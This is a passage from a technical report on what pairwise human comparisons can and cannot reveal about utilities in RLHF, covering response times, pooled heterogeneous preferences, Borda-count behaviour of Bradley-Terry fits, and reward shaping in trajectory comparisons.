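If the noise is symmetric, the momentary difference exceeds the true gap in half of all trials, and these are the fastest trials in which the better option wins. In the example with a 90% preference, the time that corresponds to the true gap is therefore when people have made 50/90, or 56%, of the majority choices. In the example with a 60% preference, it is when they have made 50/60, or 83%. If a decision takes one second divided by the momentary difference, the time is 4.5 seconds in the first example, where the gap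 is 0.22, and 0.25 seconds in the second, where the gap is 4.05. The times order the gaps correctly, although the choice probabilities do not. With rich enough options, the argument from Cauchy's equation would then determine utility up to scale and level.

Unless we assume symmetric noise, a majority choice does not show which option has the higher utility, but response times still can. If at every moment more people have already chosen A than B, A has the higher utility.

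The common timing rule seems doubtful for long texts, where much of the time goes into reading. Kaufmann and colleagues note that response times also depend on the annotator's speed and the complexity of the task. Their method, ResponseRank, therefore ranks comparisons by speed only within groups of comparisons that should be alike, such as those judged by one annotator. It trains the reward model to give quicker choices larger reward gaps. In simulations, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to do as well as a Bradley-Terry fit, and randomly shuffling the response times removed the advantage. Those simulations assumed a relation between gaps and times and gave each group a different speed.

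ResponseRank uses an ordering of utility gaps, the kind of data that Allen thought no act of choice could provide. Suppes and Winet had already shown, in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, that a suitable ordering of gaps determines utility up to the choice of zero and unit. With finite data, ResponseRank also needs a noise model for the rankings of gaps. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. When a group contains only one comparison, its loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

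When response times are missing, ResponseRank can use agreement between annotators as a measure of preference strength. But agreement estimates the choice probability, so it cannot correct for noise that varies by pair. If two answers differ only by a spelling mistake, annotators will agree almost unanimously that the one without it is better, and ResponseRank would then treat a tiny gap in utility as a large one.

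## Comparisons pooled from people with different utilities

Annotators may split over two answers because they find them close in value, or because some firmly prefer one answer and others firmly prefer the other. RLHF datasets usually pool the choices of many people, and the standard loss treats any split as noise around one shared utility. Decades ago, economists asked how much can be learned about individuals from such pooled choices.

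### Recovering a population of rankings

Suppose each person has a fixed ranking of the options and always chooses the highest-ranked one available. The share of people choosing each option then depends only on the mix of rankings in the population. Block and Marschak studied which shares such a mix can produce in 1960, and Falmagne completed the characterization in 1978. Their calculation also shows how much of the mix we can recover.

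With three options, A, B and C, we can find the share of people who hold each ranking by removing an option and seeing how choices change. The people who switch to B when A is removed are those who rank A first, B second and C third. If B's share rises from 40% to 55%, then 15% of people have the ranking ABC. The same step gives the share of each of the six rankings, so choices from all menus of three options or fewer determine the whole mix of rankings.

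With four options the calculation can tell us how many people put A and B above C, and C above D, but not how those people order A and B. Peter Fishburn used this gap in 1998 to build two different populations with identical choices, an example that Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, take as their starting point:

| Population | Half the people | The other half |
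|---|---|---|
| First | ABCD | BADC |
| Second | ABDC | BACD |

Two populations can have different preferences but produce the same choice shares from every menu. In both populations, everyone prefers A and B to C and D, half the people prefer A to B, and half prefer C to D. The people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population, but prefer D to C in the second. In either population, if a menu contains both A and B, half the people choose each. If it contains only one of them, everyone chooses that one. If it contains only C and D, half choose each. Choice shares therefore show how common each of these preferences is, but not which of them the same people hold.

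If two people agree on which options belong in the top group but order both the top group and the remaining options differently, we can exchange the lower parts of their rankings without changing any choice share. Caradonna and Turansick prove that these exchanges account for all of the ambiguity, since two populations produce the same shares exactly when a finite series of exchanges turns one into the other.

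An analyst can restore uniqueness by ruling out some rankings in advance, but the price is high. Chambers and Turansick, in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, prove that with $n$ options a set of rankings can guarantee a unique answer only if it contains at most

$$(n-2)\,2^{n-1} + 2$$

of them. The limit is 6 of 6 rankings for three options, 18 of 24 for four, and 50 of 120 for five. For nine options it is 1,794 of 362,880, about half a percent. Staying below the limit is not enough either, since Fishburn's example uses only four rankings.

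All these results assume choices from menus of every size. Pairwise choices reveal less, and even with three options they can fail to identify how rankings are distributed in the population. If half the people rank ABC and half CBA, every pair splits evenly, as it does if half rank BAC and half CAB. Asking people to choose from all three options would distinguish the two populations, because nobody in the first would choose B, while half of the second would.

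Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if everyone maximises expected utility, choices between lotteries determine the distribution of preferences. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives a short proof for money prizes that needs only pairwise choices. Suppose each person's utility is scaled to be zero for $0 and one for $100, and they can have either $50 for certain or a gamble that pays $100 with probability $t$ and nothing otherwise. They take the gamble if their utility for $50 is below $t$, so varying $t$ reveals the distribution of that utility. With more prizes, suitable lotteries give the distribution of every weighted sum of the utilities, and these distributions together determine the joint distribution of the utilities.

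The result depends on expected utility. Lin shows that it still holds under one common model of aversion to disappointment, but fails under a slightly different generalisation, weighted expected utility, when there are four or more prizes. To use the result in RLHF, developers would have to ask annotators whether they prefer answer B for certain or a coin flip between A and C. Even then, each person's zero-to-one scale is a convention, and developers could not use it to tell whether the step from worst to best matters more to one person than to another.

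### Why pooled choices can hide the average

To train one language model that serves many users best on average, it is enough to know the average utility of each answer, without the full distribution of utilities. Pooled pairwise choices do not determine these averages either.

Suppose 70% of people favour answer A over B by 1.10 and 30% favour B by 4.60, and each person follows a Bradley-Terry model. The first group chooses A 75% of the time and the second 1% of the time, so overall

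$$P(A \succ B) = 0.7\,\sigma(1.10) + 0.3\,\sigma(-4.60) \approx 52.8\%.$$

A population of identical people who favour A by 0.11 would produce the same share. But the mixed population favours B by about 0.61 on average. If a reference model gives both answers equally often and $\beta = 1$, training on the fitted reward produces A 53% of the time, while training on the average utility produces it 35% of the time.

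This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. A group that makes up 30% of the population can lower A's share by at most 30 percentage points, however strongly its members feel. If they favoured B by 46 instead of 4.60, people would still choose A 52.5% of the time, although the average gap would be 13 in favour of B. According to *The Sign Estimator*, the usual method of combining feedback gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. *Distortion of AI Alignment*, by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, studies how badly alignment methods serve the average user in the worst case when each user follows a separate Bradley-Terry model.

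Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat differences between people as one case of "hidden context". They write the utility of an option as $u(a,z)$, where $z$ stands for anything that affects the judgement but that the reward model does not receive as input. It could be the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, or the day of the week. The pooled data then contain only

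$$p(a,b) = P_z\big(u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big),$$

with ties counting half.

No method can always rank options by average utility from comparisons pooled across people with different utilities. Suppose option A is worth 0 to everyone, and each person always chooses the option worth more to them. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest. In another, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. People choose B over A half the time in both populations, but B's average utility is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Any method that uses only the choices will give the same ranking for both populations, so it must be wrong in at least one.

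This proof assumes that people choose without error, so it leaves open whether noise could help, as it does for a single person. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang showed that noise does not help under Bradley-Terry. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the impossibility to any continuous choice model with at least two options and two types of user.

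The impossibility allows each person's utilities for different responses to be completely unrelated. It does not apply when utilities are weighted sums of known features, with different weights for different people. Annotators could then compare two responses that differ only a tenth as much as A and B do. The gaps shrink to 0.11 and 0.46, where the logistic curve is nearly straight, and people choose the response resembling A 48.5% of the time. Converting this share to log-odds and multiplying by ten gives a gap of 0.59 in favour of B, close to the true average of 0.61.

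*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves a related result for voters whose preferences are vectors of length one. One comparison per voter identifies the average vector but not the spread around it, and two comparisons per voter identify the whole distribution. So the claim that pooled choices don't identify the average is too strong if utilities are linear in known features. Using small differences requires a lot of data, though, since distinguishing 48.5% from 50% takes more than 4,000 comparisons. This approach also assumes that near-identical responses are as noisy to compare as very different ones, which the earlier example of the spelling mistake makes doubtful.

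### The standard fit counts wins

If the choices do not determine average utility, what does the fitted reward measure? Siththaranjan and colleagues answer this for data in which people compare all pairs equally often. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the fitted rewards $\hat u$ satisfy

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

for every option $a$. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ if it meets each other option once, and the right side is the number it can actually expect. More predicted wins require a higher reward, so the fit ranks options by their average share of wins. This is the Borda count, a voting rule under which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. The theorem still holds if the loss includes the usual penalty on large rewards.

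An example from their proofs shows how this can go wrong even when the majority and the average agree. The middle columns give the utilities of three groups of people.

| Option | 60% of people | 30% of people | 10% of people | Average utility | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

A has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But B beats C 90% of the time, which raises B's fitted reward to about 0.15 above A's. Removing C from the data would make A rank first.

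The fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for each. This condition fails when people disagree more about some answers than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which greatly harms the students who need it.

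Borda is the only rule based on points for rank positions that we can compute from pairwise shares. We can't count first places from those shares, for example, because a population split evenly between the rankings ABC and CBA has the same shares as one split evenly between BAC and CAB, but different first-place counts. Copeland's rule, which counts how many other options each option beats by majority, also needs only pairwise shares, and it would put A first in the table, unlike Borda. The Borda ranking therefore results from the loss function that developers chose. Borda also rewards tactical voting, so annotators who understand the system could gain by misreporting their preferences.

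### Sampling one answer more often

Real datasets rarely contain all pairs equally often. Shirali and colleagues show that if developers draw both responses in a pair independently from some distribution, DPO's implied rewards follow a weighted Borda count, in which wins over frequently sampled responses count for more. Their example has two equally common types of user:

| Response | First type | Second type | Average |
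|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Users choose B over A 50.2% of the time, but they choose A over C 57.5% of the time and B over C only 52.0%. If developers sample A and B equally often, B gets the higher implied reward when C makes up 2% of the responses, and A does when C makes up 4%. This reversal happens even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences. If all users shared a single utility, the sampling could not affect the ranking. The cycle discussed earlier also made the fitted order depend on which pairs people compared, but here each type of user fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

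A and B are so close in this example that a small change decides which ranks higher. To see how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and simulated different sampling distributions. The ranking could change in 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer in 136. In half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability away from equal shares was enough to change the ranking. The result suggests that sensitivity to sampling is not limited to contrived examples, although survey options are not chatbot responses and the rewards depend on an assumed choice model.

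### Fitting a spread as well as a score

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that output a distribution of utilities for each response. One version uses normal distributions, as in the Gaussian reward model described earlier, and another outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced utility levels. A developer can then favour responses with a high 1% quantile of utility, which penalises responses that are bad in some hidden contexts.

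They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset released by Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. Because the instruction the annotators had followed could be inferred from the prompt, they used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data by the opposite criterion. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful.

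| Reward model | Labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

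Using the quantile reduced the jailbreak rate by a third in one version and by more than half in the other, with little or no loss of accuracy. In the models, the responses also explained less of the variation in utility when the labels were mixed (53% in the normal version, compared with 89% and 77% when each kind of label was used alone). That percentage is hard to interpret because it includes differences between prompts, and each prompt has its own undetermined constant.

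The choices do not determine the quantiles either. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time. If both utilities have a standard deviation of 1, A's mean is 0.36 higher than B's, and its 1% quantile is higher too. If A's standard deviation is 2 instead, a gap of 0.57 between the means fits the choices equally well, but A's 1% quantile is now much lower than B's. The formula also treats the two utilities as independent, although the same annotator judges both answers. The improvement on jailbreaks must therefore come partly from what the network generalised across prompts. That improvement is good evidence that the method can find useful signs of conflict, but weaker evidence that the fitted distributions describe the annotators.

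### Combining rewards whose levels are unknown

If we could fit a separate reward for each type of user, each reward would have its own arbitrary constant, and some ways of combining the rewards would depend on these constants. One popular rule maximises the reward of the worst-off type. Suppose the first type gives A and B rewards of 2 and 0, and the second gives them 0 and 1. If we add 10 to the first type's rewards, the second type is worse off with either option, and the rule picks B. If we add 10 to the second type's rewards instead, the rule picks A. Both versions fit the users' choices equally well.

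Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, the only combinations that avoid this problem are affine, meaning weighted sums of the types' rewards plus a constant. Adding 10 to one type's rewards raises the weighted sum equally for every response, so the ranking doesn't change. They recommend weighting all users equally, but acknowledge that the choice of weights is a social question and that policymakers might want to favour disadvantaged groups.

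Their theorem assumes that one unit of reward means the same for every type. That is doubtful, because each type's Bradley-Terry rewards are measured in units of its own choice noise. If the first type favours A by 1 and the second favours B by 0.8, the average favours A. But if the second type's choices are twice as noisy as the first's on a common scale, its gap on that scale is 1.6 and the average favours B. Choice data alone cannot determine which option the average favours on a common scale, even with unlimited data on each person.

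### Two labels from one person, or one from every type

Knowing which labels came from the same person helps in a limited way. Shirali and colleagues propose collecting comparisons in pairs, with one annotator making both, and training a model to predict the two answers jointly. They use the model to estimate how much the utility gap varies between people, then correct the DPO loss with that variance. In a simulation with three types of user, the correction moved the policy towards the best one for the average user.

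The correction relies on an approximation that works when people's gaps are close together, which they are not in the 70/30 example. Three different average gaps satisfy the corrected formula there: 0.21 in favour of A, 1.76 in favour of A, and 1.97 in favour of B. The true average is 0.61 in favour of B. Training that started from the ordinary estimate of 0.11 might well settle on 0.21, which is further from the true average.

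An exact method exists if one member of every type judges every pair. Write $\Delta_k$ for the amount by which type $k$ favours A over B. Under Bradley-Terry,

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } A)}{P(\text{all choose } B)} = \prod_k \frac{\sigma(\Delta_k)}{\sigma(-\Delta_k)} = \exp\Big(\sum_k \Delta_k\Big).$$

The unanimous cases therefore determine the sum of the gaps, and dividing by the number of types gives the average. With two equally common types whose gaps are 1.10 and −4.60, both choose A 0.7% of the time and both choose B 24.7% of the time. The log of the ratio of the first frequency to the second is −3.50, so the average gap is −1.75.

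The method discards the other three quarters of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss must waste data this way if it trains the policy directly, depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference model, and reliably finds the best policy for the average user. Fitting a reward model for each type and averaging them would use all the labels but require training and storing many models.

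They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, using simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Training on unanimous labels raised agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% for the reward model, and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. To get those labels, they kept sampling the three users' choices until all three agreed. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of better labels without accounting for the extra sampling needed to get them.

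### Choosing from three responses

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask when we can recover the full distribution of preferences from one label per person. In their model, a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the weights $\beta$ vary between people. If half the people have weights $\beta$ and the other half $-\beta$, the population splits evenly on every pair, whatever $\beta$ is. These pairwise choices therefore cannot distinguish a population with strong, opposite preferences from an indifferent one.

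Adding a third response can distinguish people with opposing preferences from people who are indifferent. Suppose a single feature has values of 1, 0 and −1 in three responses, and half the people give it a weight of 2 while the other half give it −2. Each group usually picks its favourite extreme, so only 12% of people choose the middle response, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem by Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari that choices from three or more options identify the full distribution of weights. The theorem requires the features to vary continuously around zero, people's weights to be independent of the responses they see, and extreme weights to be sufficiently rare.

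Their title refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences", but whether they are necessary depends on the goal. Under the theorem's conditions, pairwise comparisons of very similar responses reveal the average weights, as in the 70/30 example above. They don't reveal the symmetric part of the disagreement, where people with opposite tastes cancel out. Pairs could therefore be enough, in principle, for a developer who wants one policy for the average user, but not for one who wants a different policy for each type, unless each person labels many pairs. The number of labels needed from each person grows with the number of features, which is large in a language model.

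Chidambaram and colleagues find the types by training several copies of a policy at once. The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each type and retraining each copy with DPO on data weighted by those probabilities. They tested it on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one label per user. For the two opposites, accuracy was 58.4% each when users chose among three phrases, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% when they chose between two. For the remaining personality, accuracy was slightly higher with two phrases (65.1%) than with three (63.4%). Training with the true types known gave accuracies between 71% and 77%. The third option helped where the theory predicts, but one label per person was far from enough to learn the types well.

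They then combine the copies by minimising the largest regret, where a type's regret is how much reward it loses compared with its own best policy. Regret is a difference between two rewards of the same type, so the arbitrary constants cancel, which avoids the problem with maximising the lowest reward. However, this method still compares units of reward between types.

### Asking again and allowing no answer

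Even without a model of utility, developers may want to know what kind of disagreement their data contain. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that each split evenly between answers A and B. In the first, every person chooses at random each time. In the second, half the people always choose A and half always choose B. In the third, nobody has a preference, but the interface forces them to pick. Anonymous forced choices look the same in all three populations, although a developer might average out the noise in the first, personalise the model in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

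Asking the same person twice separates lasting disagreement between people from noise in each person's answers. In the 70/30 example, two different people disagree about A and B 50% of the time, but one person asked twice gives different answers only 27% of the time. If everyone had the same preferences, the two figures would be equal. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference is half the variance in people's average answers, with answers coded as +1 and −1. Letting annotators abstain shows how many have no strict preference. Their theorem shows that neither repeated questions nor abstentions provide the information the other does, so a developer needs both to tell the three populations apart.

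The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their preferences. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it would make noise look like lasting disagreement. The paper tests its theory only on simulated data, where 512 ordinary labels per question and at most 64 of each additional kind were enough to distinguish the cases reliably. With similar thresholds, guaranteeing 95% confidence for a single question takes many more, about 36,000 ordinary labels and 9,000 repeated pairs.

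Repeated labels still give little information about average utility unless each person answers very many times. Someone who chooses A 1% of the time has a utility gap of 4.60 in favour of B, and someone who chooses A 0.1% of the time has a gap of 6.91. In the 70/30 example, moving the minority from the first gap to the second would more than double the average gap in favour of B, from 0.61 to 1.30, but the change could not be detected from a handful of repetitions.

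Abstentions may also matter for ethical reasons. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that forced comparisons record a reluctant guess the same way as a clear judgement, even though the person guessing may be torn between important considerations or may think the matter trivial. A developer might reasonably give these answers different weight.

### What was already known

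Choice theorists already knew many of these negative results. Fishburn's example had shown that choice shares do not determine a distribution of rankings. The impossibility theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues follows easily from the older point that error-free choices do not reveal the size of a preference, though extending it to noisy choices needed a new argument. Fox and colleagues proved the three-option theorem for economic data. The result on affine combinations closely resembles one by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, who in 1977 derived the utilitarian sum from the requirement that shifting individuals' utility levels should not affect social choices. The newer contribution is an account of what the standard RLHF loss does with mixed data. Rajkumar and Agarwal linked such fits to the Borda count in 2014, but they did not include hidden context, and the newer analysis of how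 sampling changes the ranking goes further than theirs. The results on unanimous labels, repeated questions and abstentions are more useful to developers than another proof of non-uniqueness, because they show which additional data would answer which question.

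## Which reward functions fit comparisons of whole trajectories

So far, this report has assigned each item a single utility, even when the item was a long response. When the items are trajectories, even knowing their exact returns would not settle how to divide each return among the trajectory's steps. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which step rewards remain possible in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, which first appeared in 2022 and is the main alignment-motivated work on the subject.

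Their setting has finitely many states and actions, and a discount factor $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1. The reward $r(s,a,s')$ depends only on the current step. Trajectories are infinite, but an episode can end in a terminal state, after which all rewards are zero. People choose between trajectories according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the return as the utility and a known noise scale. Unlimited data then give the exact choice probability for every pair of trajectories that the environment allows.

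The classical result about utility differences also holds for trajectories, so the comparisons determine all returns up to one shared constant. The remaining question is which step rewards produce those returns.

### Different steps, same returns

Suppose an assistant receives a vague request. It can answer at once, or it can ask a question first and then give a careful or a careless reply. The discount factor is 0.9.

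| Step | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask a question | 1 | 10 |
| Careful reply after the question | 0 | −10 |
| Careless reply after the question | −1 | −11 |

With the original rewards, asking and then replying carefully earns 1 and then 0, so the return is 1. With the altered rewards it earns 10 and then −10, and the return is still $10 + 0.9 \times (-10) = 1$. Under both sets of rewards, a careless reply after the question gives a return of 0.1, and answering at once gives 0.5. Comparisons of whole conversations therefore cannot distinguish the two sets, even though the altered rewards assign a large negative reward to every reply after a question.

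The altered rewards come from potential shaping. Choose a potential $h(s)$ for every state, with $h = 0$ at terminal states, and set

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

In the example, $h$ is 10 in the state after the question and zero elsewhere. Asking leads into that state and gains $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, while each reply leaves it and loses 10.

Adding up the shaping terms over the first $n$ steps of a trajectory gives

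$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n h(s_n) - h(s_0).$$

Everything in between cancels, because step $t$ adds $\gamma^{t+1}h(s_{t+1})$ and the next step subtracts the same amount. The term $\gamma^n h(s_n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so for a full trajectory

$$G'(\xi) = G(\xi) - h(s_0).$$

If $h$ equals $k$ in every state where a trajectory can start, all returns fall by $k$ and no choice probability changes. Skalse and colleagues call such a potential $k$-initial.

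They also prove the converse, that comparisons can detect every other change, except in the rewards of steps that no trajectory ever takes. Suppose $r$ and $r'$ are two rewards with $G(\xi) - G'(\xi) = k$ for every trajectory from a starting state. Take a state $s$ that some trajectory reaches after $n$ steps. Write $\zeta$ for those steps and $\xi_s$ for any continuation from $s$. The return of the whole is $G(\zeta) + \gamma^n G(\xi_s)$, and likewise for $G'$, so

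$$G(\xi_s) - G'(\xi_s) = \frac{k - G(\zeta) + G'(\zeta)}{\gamma^n}.$$

The right side doesn't depend on the continuation, so the left side must be the same for every continuation from $s$. Call it $h(s)$. The reward of a step from $s$ to $s'$ is the return from $s$ minus the discounted return from $s'$, which gives

$$r'(s,a,s') = G'(\xi_s) - \gamma G'(\xi_{s'}) = r(s,a,s') + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

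So $r'$ is a shaped version of $r$.

Counting confirms this for the assistant. There are four step rewards, and comparing the three trajectories gives two independent differences. That leaves two free numbers, the potential at the start and the potential after the question. In general, there is one free number for each non-terminal state that trajectories reach only after the start, plus one that all the starting states share. Asking annotators for exact returns instead of comparisons would remove only the shared one.

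### What other kinds of comparison determine

Skalse and colleagues prove similar theorems for several kinds of data. A fragment is a finite piece of a trajectory and may begin in any state. A step is impossible if the environment never produces it, and unreachable if no trajectory from a starting state contains it. A lottery is a gamble over full trajectories, and people judge it by its expected return.

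| Unlimited data | What they leave undetermined | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Exactly the rewards of impossible steps | 3.8 |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Exactly $k$-initial shaping and the rewards of unreachable steps | 3.9 |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | The rewards of impossible steps and at least the unit of reward; at most, any change that keeps the order of the step rewards and keeps zero at zero | 3.10 |
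| Error-free comparisons of full trajectories | At least $k$-initial shaping, the unit of reward and the rewards of unreachable steps | 3.11 |
| Error-free choices between lotteries | Exactly $k$-initial shaping, the unit of reward and the rewards of unreachable steps | 3.12 |

The two theorems on noisy comparisons determine the unit of reward only because they assume the noise scale is known. If we treat that scale as a convention, as we do with single items, noisy comparisons of full trajectories determine exactly as much about the reward function as choices between lotteries do.

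Comparing fragments determines more about the reward function than comparing whole trajectories. The proof uses a fragment with no steps, whose return is zero. In the model, people choose a single step with reward $r$ over this empty fragment with probability $\sigma(r)$, so the log-odds of that choice equal $r$. The empty fragment works like an outside option of known value. When "no answer" was the outside option for 1,000 prompts, setting its utility to zero for every prompt took 999 extra assumptions. Here the model already contains those assumptions, because it defines a return as a sum of rewards and a sum with no terms is zero in every state. A judge who fits the model must therefore consider stopping equally good in every state.

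This works even if annotators never see empty clips. If they compare a one-step fragment with the same fragment extended by a second step, the gap in returns is $\gamma$ times the second reward. This requires fragments of different lengths. If every clip instead has $n$ steps and can begin anywhere, in an environment without terminal states, adding a constant to every step reward changes all returns equally, so the comparisons don't depend on the constant.

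No other change escapes detection. Let $d_t$ be the change in the reward of step $t$, and suppose that every clip's return changes by $k$. Two overlapping clips, one from step 0 and one from step 1, then give $d_0 - \gamma^n d_n = (1-\gamma)k$. Applying the same equation to $d_n$, then to $d_{2n}$ and so on, gives

$$d_0 = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,k}{1-\gamma^n},$$

which is the same number for every step. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on the length of clips to future work, but this simple case shows that such limits matter.

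A more serious worry about short clips is that people may judge where a clip is heading. If a clip stops just before a robot reaches its goal, an annotator will probably give the robot credit for reaching it. Suppose that outcomes are predictable and the annotator adds the value $V(s_n)$ of the last state, meaning the best return still available from there, and subtracts the value of the first. The annotator then judges the clip by $G(\zeta) + \gamma^n V(s_n) - V(s_0)$, which is the return after shaping with $h = V$. Fitting returns to these choices would recover the shaped reward, even though it should recover $r$ itself according to the theorem on fragments. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues have proposed a similar model of preferences, based on regret.

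### Rankings without errors

Error-free comparisons of fragments constrain the reward function more in some environments than in others, as Skalse and colleagues show with two small examples. In the first, a single state offers two actions with rewards of 1 and $1+\gamma$. Taking the higher-reward action once is exactly as good as taking the other twice, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. In the second, a single step with a positive reward leads to a state where nothing further happens, so any positive reward for that step fits the comparisons.

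Skalse and colleagues say noisy data has an advantage because noiseless comparisons reveal only ordinal information. This is true of the returns, but the example with the tie shows that a ranking of sums can reveal the sizes of their parts. Duncan Luce and John Tukey built a theory of measurement on this fact in 1964.

For full trajectories, the theorem lists changes to the reward that never affect error-free comparisons, but there can be others. In the assistant example, the ranking puts asking and replying carefully first, answering at once second, and asking and replying carelessly last. Answering at once could have any return between 0.1 and 1 without changing this ranking. Skalse later proved that with a discount factor of at least 0.5, a ranking of all conceivable trajectories, including those that the environment rules out, leaves only $k$-initial shaping and the unit of reward undetermined.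 This is because, at such discount factors, the returns of trajectories that mix steps worth 0 and 1 fill a whole interval, so any other reward can be measured by comparison with them.

Preferences between lotteries directly reveal the missing information about the relative sizes of differences in return. If the best conversation has return 1, answering at once has return 0.5, and the worst conversation has return 0.1, someone who maximises expected return would be indifferent between answering at once and a lottery with about a 44% chance of the best conversation and the worst otherwise, since $0.44 \times 1 + 0.56 \times 0.1$ is about 0.5. That probability shows that the return from answering at once lies about 44% of the way from the worst return to the best.

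### The one-step case

RLHF on single responses is the one-step case, where the prompt $x$ is the starting state, the response $y$ is the action, and the episode then ends. Since the potential of a terminal state is zero, shaping changes the reward to $r(x,y) - h(x)$. If people compare responses across prompts, $h$ must equal $k$ for every prompt, so the theorem identifies the reward up to one common shift. If they compare only responses to the same prompt, $h(x)$ can be any function of the prompt, so the reward is identified only up to a shift $c(x) = -h(x)$, as in the Bradley-Terry analysis of prompts.

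Rawat works through a case like this in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026). An engine has low or high mileage, and the owner can keep or replace it in each state. DPO's formula gives rewards that are 0.76 too low at low mileage and 0.10 too high at high mileage, yet these rewards predict every preference correctly.

If only trajectories that start in the same state are compared, the potential at each starting state can still take any value when trajectories have more than one step, because the proof above works with a separate $k$ for each starting state. Skalse and colleagues assume comparisons across starting states, which annotators of language model outputs normally don't make.

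Suppose instead that annotators compare single turns, judging only the immediate reward. They compare asking with answering at once, and a careful reply with a careless one. Adding 5 to the rewards of both the careful and careless replies then changes none of the annotators' choices, but it adds 4.5 to the return from asking first. This is the problem described earlier for assistants that influence their next prompt. Shaping avoids it because changing a state's potential changes the rewards for steps into and out of that state together.

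### Shaping, lotteries and the econometrics of planning

Potential shaping comes from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. They wanted to speed up learning by adding terms to the reward, and they proved that terms of this form never change which policies are best. They also proved a converse, that any term of another form changes the best policy in some environment. A theory of comparisons needs a different converse, about returns in one given environment, which Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022.

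The theorem on lotteries draws even more on earlier work. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences over gambles determine utility up to the choice of zero and unit. Skalse and colleagues cite this result and translate it from returns to step rewards.

Econometricians met the same ambiguity in a different kind of data. In dynamic discrete choice, nobody compares trajectories. The researcher observes what people who plan ahead do in each state and tries to infer their rewards. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard model, in which a person values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. If $Q(s,a)$ is this total and each action also has standard Gumbel noise, the log-odds of two actions are

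$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) credits this use of choice probabilities to Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller, who published it in 1993.

The formula is the Bradley-Terry result once more, with long-run values in place of utilities. Getting from there to the rewards runs into shaping. Write $p(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. For any function $h$, the rewards

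$$r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

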